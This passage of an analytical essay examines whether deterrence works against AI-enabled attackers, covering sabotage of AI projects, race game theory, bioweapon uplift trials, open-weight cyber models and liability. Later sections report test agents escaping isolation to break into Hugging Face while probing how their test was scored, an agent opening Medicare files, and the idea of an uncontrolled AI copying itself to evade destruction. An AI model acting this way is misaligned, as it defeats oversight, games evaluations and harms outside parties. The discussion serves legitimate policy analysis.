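A greater danger is that someone crosses the line by accident. If each operation had a 0.1% chance of doing serious unintended damage, the chance of at least one such accident in a year would be about 10% with a hundred operations and 63% with a thousand. Lohn expects AI to increase the number of attacks, which he warns could raise the risk of escalation even if each attack became safer.

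### Racing to build a superintelligence

*Superintelligence* means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can deter each other from racing to build it. Dan Hendrycks directs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

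1. A state tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals are in danger whatever happens. If the state loses control of the AI, everybody may die, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them.
3. The rivals therefore spy on the project and prepare to disable it.
4. The state knows this, expects to lose its project before completion, and does not try.

The rivals could try increasingly drastic ways to stop the project. They might bribe insiders to tamper with the AI or its training data, or have hackers quietly spoil its training, much as Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the *datacentres*, the buildings that hold the computers, and then bomb the buildings themselves. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

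Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would notice a violation because large AI projects are hard to hide. Satellites can spot big datacentres, and a single flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program may be enough for rivals to spy on the developers. States could also accept inspections, perhaps by an AI that reported whether a site was following the rules and revealed nothing else. Burying the datacentres would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

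Much of the scheme copies Cold War practice. The superpowers limited their missile defences in 1972, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their datacentres. They recommend building datacentres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They think MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, as long as those powers recognise it.

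### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Michael Mazarr, who counts the defender's will among the conditions for deterrence, criticised MAIM in March 2025 with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a country that is building AI, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens a country that has already launched an attack. They also doubted that a government could count on finding and disabling a rival's project, since the rival could spread it over many sites and defend them.

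David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, was more sympathetic to MAIM but thought it needed a better red line. Rivals have to be able to see when someone crosses the line, early enough to act. Outsiders may not be able to tell when AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves without human help, which is the obvious place to draw the line, and by then it may be too late to act.

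That line is also vulnerable to the salami tactics that worried Schelling. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully automated AI research from research in which AI merely assists, but a laboratory can move from one to the other a few tasks at a time, and no single step would seem worth a war. They list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, agree in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are. They also ask whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets in a war.

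The penalty may be too small as well. Suppose that a decisive lead is worth 100 to a government, that the attempt costs 10, and that its rivals will do no more than ruin the project. The attempt is worth making unless they have more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If they have a 90% chance of noticing the project, an 80% chance of deciding that it has crossed the line and an 80% chance of disabling it, they have only a 58% chance of stopping it. If they also did 50 units of other damage whenever they stopped it, they would need a 60% chance to deter the attempt, slightly more than they have. A government that could afford three attempts would have about an 81% chance that at least one succeeded.

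Secret sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour because it causes less diplomatic trouble, is an especially weak threat. They observe that AI training is unpredictable enough to hide sabotage, since a spoiled result may look like an ordinary fault. But if a government blames a bug, it learns nothing about its rivals' determination. It might also blame its rivals for a real bug if it suspects sabotage.

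Hendrycks and colleagues cite two historical examples of the urge to stop a rival early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both examples weaken their case to some extent, because the United States attacked neither country and both built nuclear weapons. A state starting an AI project today might therefore reasonably expect its rivals to hold back too.

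The most important difference from nuclear deterrence is timing. A state with missiles hidden at sea can wait, because it can retaliate after an attack. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, since the finished AI might defend the datacentres or defeat the saboteurs. This is the reasoning behind Hobbes's anticipation, and it gives a frightened government a reason to strike on weak evidence.

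### Why waiting may not buy safety

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that the danger of the technology will not slow the race. Two governments are close to building an AI that can do all human mental work. Whoever uses it first wins a prize *V*, and the other gets nothing. The AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each government *R*, whoever caused it. Going first also costs an investment *I*. On average the two choices are worth:

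- going first: *sV* − (1 − *s*)*R* − *I*
- waiting while the rival goes first: −(1 − *s*)*R*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Going first is better by *sV* − *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

In a nuclear standoff, a government survives if it waits and risks retaliation only if it strikes, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to strike. Tan concludes that the AI race has "no credible threat of a second strike". The loser cannot retaliate against a winner that dominates it completely, and holding back from the race does not protect anyone from a rival's mistake.

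The table uses invented numbers, with *V* at 100, *I* at 10 and an 80% chance that the AI is safe. The last column extends Tan's model to include the possibility that the rival also waits, in which case neither side gains or loses anything.

| Cost of a catastrophe (*R*) | Going first | Waiting while the rival goes first | Chance that the rival also waits at which waiting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
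| 100 | 50 | −20 | none is high enough |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 35% |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400 | 17.5% |

In the two lower rows, a government that is sure its rival will go ahead also goes ahead, although it expects a disaster. Tan calls this the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. But if the government thinks its rival might hold back, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. As the last column shows, with *R* at 2,000 a government does better to hold back if it sees even a one in five chance that its rival will.

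Tan reports a similar result from a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control of the AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes governments deciding whether to race, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. So the disagreement is partly about whether governments can still change each other's expectations, a problem Hobbes's moderates also faced.

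A government's confidence in its own safety work can give it more reason to go first. If each government thinks its own AI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 125 with *R* at 1,000, and to 175 with *R* at 2,000. The governments that most fear a catastrophe would then have the most reason to hurry.

Tan's remedies change what each side stands to win or lose. If the loser could count on 40% of the prize, the advantage of going first would fall from 70 to 6. A penalty would also work if it fell only on whoever goes first, because a penalty on both sides would cancel out. Tan suggests that developers deposit money, which they would lose if they released an AI without a safety certificate. A reliable threat of sabotage would be a penalty of this kind. But rival states have nobody to hold the deposit or enforce the sharing of the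 prize, and Tan expects that even good inspections would leave a danger near the finish, when the government that is behind sees that it is about to lose.

His result also depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Today the loser of an AI race between the United States and China would still have nuclear weapons, and a winner who tried to conquer it would risk losing its own cities. The loser would lose everything only if the winner's AI could take those weapons away.

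### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Each superpower's retaliatory force could have survived a first strike because the other could not find its submarines or destroy all of its missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, or locate missiles carried on trucks. Missile defences improved by AI might then stop any missiles that survived the first strike.

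Generous and colleagues argue that progress might be sudden on military problems that are hard to solve but whose proposed solutions are easy to check, such as identifying undersea vehicles. They estimate that a small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could produce and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so they could succeed even if each idea had only a tiny chance of working. Defences change much more slowly. The United States began building the first of its next missile submarines, the Columbia class, in 2020. It should be finished in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century.

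They knew of no AI breakthrough by November 2025 that could undermine American military superiority, though they pointed out that any country that made one would keep it secret. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more sceptical about the danger in a *Foreign Affairs* article of August 2025. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its opponent's weapons at about the same time, and they doubted AI would soon make any leader confident of doing so. AI can analyse only what sensors detect, and seawater still blocks light and radar. The side hiding its weapons can also use AI, for example to design better decoys.

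The simple model shows how good the search would have to be. Suppose a country's only survivable weapons are on four submarines at sea, and it always identifies its attacker and always retaliates if it can. *G* is 5, and *D* and *L* are 100.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all four | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 93% |
| 90% | 66% | 31% |
| 99% | 96% | below zero |

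An attacker with a 50% chance of destroying each submarine has gained almost nothing. Even with a 90% chance, he would still run a one in three risk of losing his cities. But the table assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others', and a new way of detecting submarines would probably work on all of them or on none. In that case, having more submarines would help less than having different kinds of weapon. Generous and colleagues recommend such variety, although they admit that it might start an arms race.

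Fear of a breakthrough could do harm even without one. A government that thought its submarines could be found might plan to launch its other missiles at the first warning. An officer in Petrov's position would then have less reason to treat an alarm showing only a few missiles as false.

I think AI has probably not yet made a major power's nuclear forces vulnerable, and that a small nuclear state with a few submarines or trucks has more reason to worry. The evidence is thin because the people who know most about submarine detection cannot publish what they know.

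### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments could reduce some of these dangers by talking. Before President Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, an account that often reflects official Chinese thinking said the parties must jointly draw a clear line between real security threats and "mere technological competition", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

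The United States and China were already arguing about whether *distillation*, which means training one AI on the answers of another, was legitimate. In an advisory, the United States accused four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using it to copy the abilities of American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. According to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, the Chinese commerce ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a common practice, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese companies.

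On 25 September, after the summit, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

An incident channel could help in some of the situations described above. A government whose training run had failed could ask about sabotage before retaliating, and one whose AI agent had damaged a foreign network by mistake could say so quickly. Either might lie, but it would lose some credibility if its denial later proved false. MAIM also needs a limit on what each side may build, and the channel does not set one. The two governments have so far agreed on a place to discuss that limit.

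### Verdict on each condition

| Condition | Cyber attack | Race for superintelligence | Search for nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few players, each identifiable | Partly. Few states can do great damage, but AI is adding skilled criminals to the suspects | Mostly. Few states can compete and big datacentres are visible, but secret sabotage is hard to trace | Yes. Few states could use the result, and the victim would know who had attacked |
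| Retaliation survives a first strike | Yes. The victim keeps its other forces | Doubtful. Rivals may have to act before the leader succeeds | Probably yes today, but AI could end it |
| Something to lose | Yes | Yes, but losing only the project may not be enough | Yes |
| A clear line | Only for very destructive attacks | No | Yes for using nuclear weapons, none for searching |

States with AI therefore still have a great deal to lose, and in the worst kinds of attack their victims could usually identify them. The condition they meet least well is the clear line. For cyber attacks, an unclear line mostly means that states go on spying and stealing, which their rivals can survive. In the race to build AI, it could lead one government to bomb another's datacentres over a harmless project, or to fail to act against a dangerous one.

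Searching for submarines is more dangerous in one respect, because the searcher crosses no recognised line until it attacks. Neither superpower treated the American tracking of Soviet submarines as an act of war. A government that used AI to track an entire fleet would have good reason to keep it secret, and its rival might keep relying on a deterrent that no longer worked.

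## Do individuals, small groups and AI agents meet the conditions?

A government that attacks with AI still has cities, armies and an economy for its victims to threaten. A person acting alone has only his life, freedom and belongings to lose, and a few people no longer value even those. But unlike Hobbes's individuals, nearly all the people who gain dangerous abilities from AI live under a government, whose police and courts can still punish a killer after his victim is dead. Whether the threat of punishment deters them depends on how many of them there are, whether the authorities can find them, and whether they care about being caught.

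### How much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory

The usual fear is that AI will let an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of this in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that represented the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading language models, the AI behind chatbots, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

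Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did help with parts of the work. In the AI group 69% grew cells, against 55% in the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

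These results don't rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but hardly anyone succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models have improved since.

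Some of the AI group failed because the AI gave them bad advice. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, of whom 12 finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 of the 56 used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%, and lack of practical skill may explain fewer of the failures. The people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

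AI already seems to help more with tasks outside the lab than with lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading model.

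The AI developer Reflection reports more reassuring results in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It compared its Beam model with the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning how to reconstruct a virus, and concluded that neither materially helped them. However, the sample was small and one result was an extreme outlier, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

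Specialists disagree about how much attackers' inexperience protects against biological attacks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak call relying on it a weak security strategy in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report, thinks AI is advancing very fast in biology but has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). On this evidence, AI has probably increased the number of people who could plan a biological attack more than the number who could carry one out. This second number is very uncertain because the laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year old.

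### Models that nobody can recall

A cyber attacker needs no laboratory, so the main question is which models he can get. Companies usually keep their most capable models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards, and its developer cannot take it back.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has estimated how long the strongest cyber abilities are available only in models that companies control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from February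 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. A long attempt cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI warns against applying its estimate to fields other than cyber attacks. AISI also doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, so the gap may have widened again.

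Even a gap of a year or two would only delay the spread of these abilities. Once a comparable model is free to download, attackers can use it without leaving records with a company, which makes them much harder to identify. The delay still gives defenders time to repair their systems.

### Attackers who want to live

Many possible attackers have plenty to lose. Lohn sorts cyber attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, activists, thrill seekers and insiders, and most people in the middle of that list want to stay alive and out of prison. Unlike Hobbes's moderates, they don't strike first out of fear, and many would keep at least part of what they gained. For them, the simple model reduces to comparing the gain *G* with the expected punishment *rD*. The numbers below are invented.

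| Attacker | Gain | Loss if punished | Chance of identification | Chance of punishment once identified | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal whose government prosecutes him | 5 | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Criminal whose government shelters him | 5 | 100 | 40% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Thrill seeker sure that nobody will catch him | 1 | 100 | 0.5%, by his own estimate | 50% | 0.25 |
| Attacker who expects to die | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

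Lohn notes that criminals who attack foreign victims often live in countries that protect them, and that some take direction from the host government. As with terrorists, threatening that government may work better than threatening the criminals.

Thrill seekers pose a different problem. Lohn describes them as people with little skill who use ready-made tools out of curiosity and may do damage by accident. They have as much to lose as anyone, but they cannot weigh the punishment for harm they do not foresee. AI gives them far more capable tools without improving their judgement.

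The other two conditions hold fairly well for attackers who want to live. A hacker or a poisoner can rarely disable the state that would punish him. Every country forbids mass murder, and a would-be mass murderer knows he is breaking the law, though a student who tries out an AI agent on a stranger's server may not.

Biological attackers are the hardest to identify. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators, killing five people. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, an innocent scientist who later received a $5.8 million settlement. In 2008 it concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who worked at an Army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. Someone who watched that investigation while considering a similar attack might reasonably have thought his own chance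 of punishment was quite low.

In a paper listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says it thinks the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next biological attack. It adds that AI could design biological agents that existing methods would fail to trace, though AI could also help investigators. Generous and colleagues worry about diseases that take a long time to appear, because investigators would have to work with old evidence.

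Investigators must also rule out a natural outbreak or an accident before they look for a culprit. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published at Harvard in August 2026, therefore recommends a national attribution service. The service would have a reference library of the signs that engineering leaves in organisms, covering laboratories that work with dangerous diseases.

### Attackers who do not

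Better tracing will not deter someone who plans to die in the attack. When such people belonged to a terrorist organisation, one answer was to threaten its financiers and the governments that sheltered it. AI may make such threats less effective by doing the work of some of the helpers. If a plot needs five helpers, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing his nerve or going to the police, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If AI replaces four of them, the chance falls to 10%. If the attacker needs no help, the authorities have nobody else to threaten.

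Some groups have a great deal to lose and attack anyway. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, valuable property and its own scientists. In June 1994 it released nerve gas in Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police first suspected a local man, and the sect initially went unpunished. In March 1995, when its leaders expected a police raid, it released the gas on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Japan hanged the leader, Shoko Asahara, and twelve followers in 2018. The prospect of punishment seems to have made the sect carry out the second attack sooner, much as fear leads people to strike first in Hobbes's account of anticipation.

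Aum had also tried to make biological weapons and failed despite its money and scientists, which is some evidence that the practical barriers were high in the 1990s. Its failure is also a reason to take the laboratory trials seriously, since a group like Aum could supply the equipment and patience that a lone novice lacks.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis in which cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries have to rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme. The Belfer Center considers punishment and denial "increasingly insufficient" and wants to add resilience, meaning fast detection, treatment and recovery, so that an attacker expects to achieve less. Resilience might discourage an attacker who wants to start a pandemic, but it would probably matter less to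 one who would be satisfied with a few deaths.

### AI agents that nobody told to attack

In 2026 some break-ins had no human attacker. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in to its systems. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

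On 18 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about this twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

Hugging Face could hardly have prevented the July attack by threatening retaliation. If METR is right, the agents were not hostile to the company and attacked its systems only as a means to a goal they were pursuing in the test. To deter them, a threat would have had to put that goal at risk, for example with a failing score for leaving the test, and the testers would have had to notice that the agents had left.

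The two incidents also show how much identification can depend on the developer. Hugging Face knew it had an intruder, but it was the company running the agents that connected them to the intrusion. In the Australian case, a government could not respond to an intrusion it had not heard of. Agents like these may leave ample records, but the company that holds those records has reasons to keep quiet.

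### What could an agent lose?

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work against a powerful AI outside human control. Such an AI might not notice threats, weigh consequences or change its behavior to avoid punishment. Sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power. They think such an AI may be unlikely in the near term.

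Their argument is strongest for an AI that has no long-term goal. An AI with one would usually need computers and electricity to reach it, and people could threaten to take those away. But copying would protect the AI, much as submarines protected the superpowers' missiles. If people had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, they would have a 12% chance of destroying all twenty copies if there were twenty, and about a 0.003% chance of destroying them all if there were a hundred. Punishing one copy might also not matter to the rest. In July, deleting one of the 700 agents would not have harmed the other 699, unless they needed its help.

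Threatening to destroy the AI could also make matters worse. If it had some reason to keep running, the threat would restrain it only if it expected people to spare it if it complied.

Experiments offer a little evidence on how language models respond to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

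Opponents backed down after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal; at most, they reduced the violence. The models also did not treat the first use of a nuclear weapon as the special line it became among governments.

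At face value this is bad news, since each player knew its opponent and had a country to lose, but the threats were aimed at a character the model was playing. Nothing happened to the model itself when its imaginary country was destroyed. Every game also produced a winner, which may have rewarded boldness. Behaviour changed a great deal with the rules. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. There were no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three models.

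Payne's results are therefore more useful as a warning about letting a language model advise a government in a crisis than as a guide to how an AI agent would respond to a threat against itself. But they are a reason not to assume that a threat which would frighten a person would have the same effect on an AI.

### Threatening the developer

Developers are much easier to threaten than their agents. Few companies can build the most capable models, and they have money, customers and executives who want to stay out of prison. A court could normally still punish the company after an accident with an agent. The condition developers meet least well is having a clear line they must not cross, because hacking laws generally apply to people who mean to break in, and METR's account of what happened in July describes agents pursuing a test score, with no employee ordering an attack.

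A law could make the line clearer by holding developers liable for any serious harm their agents do, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 10 and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%, and that the accident would do 1,000 in harm. The safeguard prevents 15 in harm on average, so a company that always had to pay for the harm would buy it. If victims traced the harm and won in court only half the time, the safeguard would save the company only 7.5, and the company would not buy it. Doubling the damages would make the safeguard worth buying again.

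Liability fails for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company is worth 500 and its AI could do 100,000 in harm. A safeguard that cut the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5% would save the public 500 on average but the company only 2.5. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested, as a remedy, charging extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, while the company can still pay.

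Heavy penalties also give companies a reason to hide accidents. If a company pays 20 for an accident it reports, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering one it doesn't report, it does better to keep quiet unless the penalty for concealment is above 200. The Nuer horror of hidden killings similarly discouraged concealment.

The Belfer Center recommends mandatory incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, along with tax credits and some protection from lawsuits for organisations that accept independent audits and rigorous testing. The legal protection would make cooperation more attractive but reduce what a careless company stands to lose.

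None of this helps much once a model is free to download. The developer cannot see how people use the model and so cannot report or stop misuse, which means a threat against the developer has to work before the release. After that, the authorities can threaten only the person running the agent, if they can find him, and there may be no such person if the agent is out of control.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

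In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to give AI systems a stake in keeping the peace. They are concerned with future systems that can use long-term plans to pursue goals people do not share. People could shut such a system down, and it could try to disable them first. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, the game Rawls and Gauthier used to interpret Hobbes.

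Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. These economic rights would let people and AI systems make many small deals that benefit both, and whichever side attacked would lose all the later ones. They compare this to the idea that trade discourages war between countries. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little for human safety. Their proposal is meant to protect people and does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

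Suppose that trade is worth 2 a year to an AI system, that a successful attack would bring it 10 once and end the trade, and that it values each year's gain at a fraction *d* of the year before. Peace is then worth 2 / (1 − *d*), which is more than 10 if *d* is above 0.8. If people's work became less useful and the trade was worth only 0.1 a year, *d* would have to be above 0.99 for peace to be worth more than an attack. Trade is therefore a weaker reason for peace if AI systems come to need people less, which is also when they would be most dangerous.

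Starting with small deals partly answers Hoekstra's objection that the first encounter between Hobbes's individuals might be kill or be killed, because trust could grow while little was at stake. However, an AI system with property could spend it on preparing an attack. The system would also have to believe that a government would not cancel its rights later, and governments have often taken property from people they came to fear.

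The proposal does not fit the agents of July 2026 very well. They were working inside a test, and METR's account gives no sign that they wanted anything that would outlast it. Such an agent would have little use for property, so threatening to take its property away would do little to deter it.

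## If some attackers cannot be deterred, must control be concentrated?

Threats have little effect on attackers who expect to die, attackers nobody can trace, and AI agents with nothing to lose. The obvious alternative is to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. Some writers go further and conclude that a few governments, or even one person, should control it.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post by an author whom readers address as Felix, makes the case outright. It runs roughly as follows:

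1. Advanced AI will let people design cheap weapons that could kill enormous numbers.
2. Training an AI of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more and more people will be able to have one.
3. Nobody can build a good enough defence against every such weapon.
4. Mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of armed parties grows.
5. A central authority must therefore control the technology before it spreads, and must be strong enough to stop anyone else from acquiring it.

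Felix expects the American and Chinese governments to take over the leading AI companies and do this together. Ordinary people could still use AI, but only after the authority had made sure that, for example, a medical AI would refuse to design a bioweapon.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Many cities would be destroyed even if governments confiscated batteries and executed people for owning glass. His hypothesis is that some future technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at acting together. By devastation he means at least 15% of humanity dead, or world output cut by more than half for over a decade. The "apocalyptic residual" is his term for people who would cause such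 devastation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Step 4 is the best supported, since a million possible attackers give deterrence far more chances to fail than nine governments do. Step 3 is less certain. Step 5 does not follow directly from step 4, because mutual deterrence is only one way to stop an attacker.

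### Can defence keep up?

Step 3 assumes *offense dominance*, meaning that attacking is cheaper or easier than defending. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, argues that there is no single balance between the two. The evidence does differ a good deal between biology and computing.

In biology the attacker probably has the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself while researchers are still working on a treatment, and that many viruses have no cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites one study suggesting that biology favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. One study is limited evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

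Software is harder to judge. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not fixed. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If a program had ten flaws, each with an independent 61% chance of being patched, the chance of fixing all ten would be 0.7%. But an intruder usually has to take several steps after getting in, and the defender may notice any of them. If each of ten steps carries an independent 20% risk of detection, the intruder has only an 11% chance of finishing unseen.

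*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests in which each side attacked the other's systems while keeping its own running. Under strict definitions of a successful defence, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success rates was not statistically significant. That does not prove the rates were equal, and the contests were artificial. Other evidence suggests that attackers have an advantage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes attackers who hide new flaws in patches they submit to volunteer software maintainers. It cites research that puts the cost of such an attack at about a thousandth of the cost of defending against it, and finds that automated defences catch only about 62% of these attacks.

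Much depends on who is defending. Hendrycks and colleagues think that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can resist attacks well. Power grids and water systems may run for years with known flaws, because the operators can't switch them off to install a patch or the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

Good news about software does not refute step 3, because Felix's argument needs only one cheap and catastrophic weapon that nobody can defend against. He suggests *mirror life*, among others. These are bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise, though Hendrycks and colleagues describe them as formidable to create. He also argues that an attacker can overwhelm a defence prepared for one pandemic by starting two, and that spending on defence must grow exponentially as threats multiply. The last claim goes too far.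 Even if every weapon needed its own billion-dollar defence, spending would grow only in proportion to the number of weapons, and some defences, such as masks, work against many diseases.

If the weapons that cannot be defended against turn out to be biological, the natural response is to control biology and the few AI models that help most with it. The argument for controlling AI in general depends on AI systems being able to design every kind of weapon.

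### Deterrence by a sovereign

Step 4 is about mutual deterrence, in which the victim or his friends have to retaliate. People who live under a government don't depend on that. A murderer cannot disarm the police and courts, so *q*, the chance that a first strike removes the power to punish, is close to zero even when the victim is asleep and alone. Hobbes's own remedy was a government that punishes attackers, which works without a balance of power between citizens.

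The state Hobbes describes also leaves dangerous things in private hands. In *Leviathan*, a man arms himself when he goes on a journey, though he knows there are laws and public officers. Hobbes wanted to concentrate the power to judge and punish, but he did not ask the sovereign to own all the weapons. Modern states similarly let people buy cars and kitchen knives, license guns in most places, and forbid nerve gas altogether. So even if Hobbes was right about individuals, it does not follow that one body must hold all the dangerous technology.

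The law never stops everyone, however, and how much this matters depends on how destructive the weapons are. Suppose that a thousand people a year would attack strangers without laws, and that the law stops 99% of them. If each of the remaining ten kills five people, fifty people die, and most countries would consider that a success. If each can kill a million, ten million die. Bostrom makes the general point that, for the world to stay safe, more destructive weapons must be harder to make.

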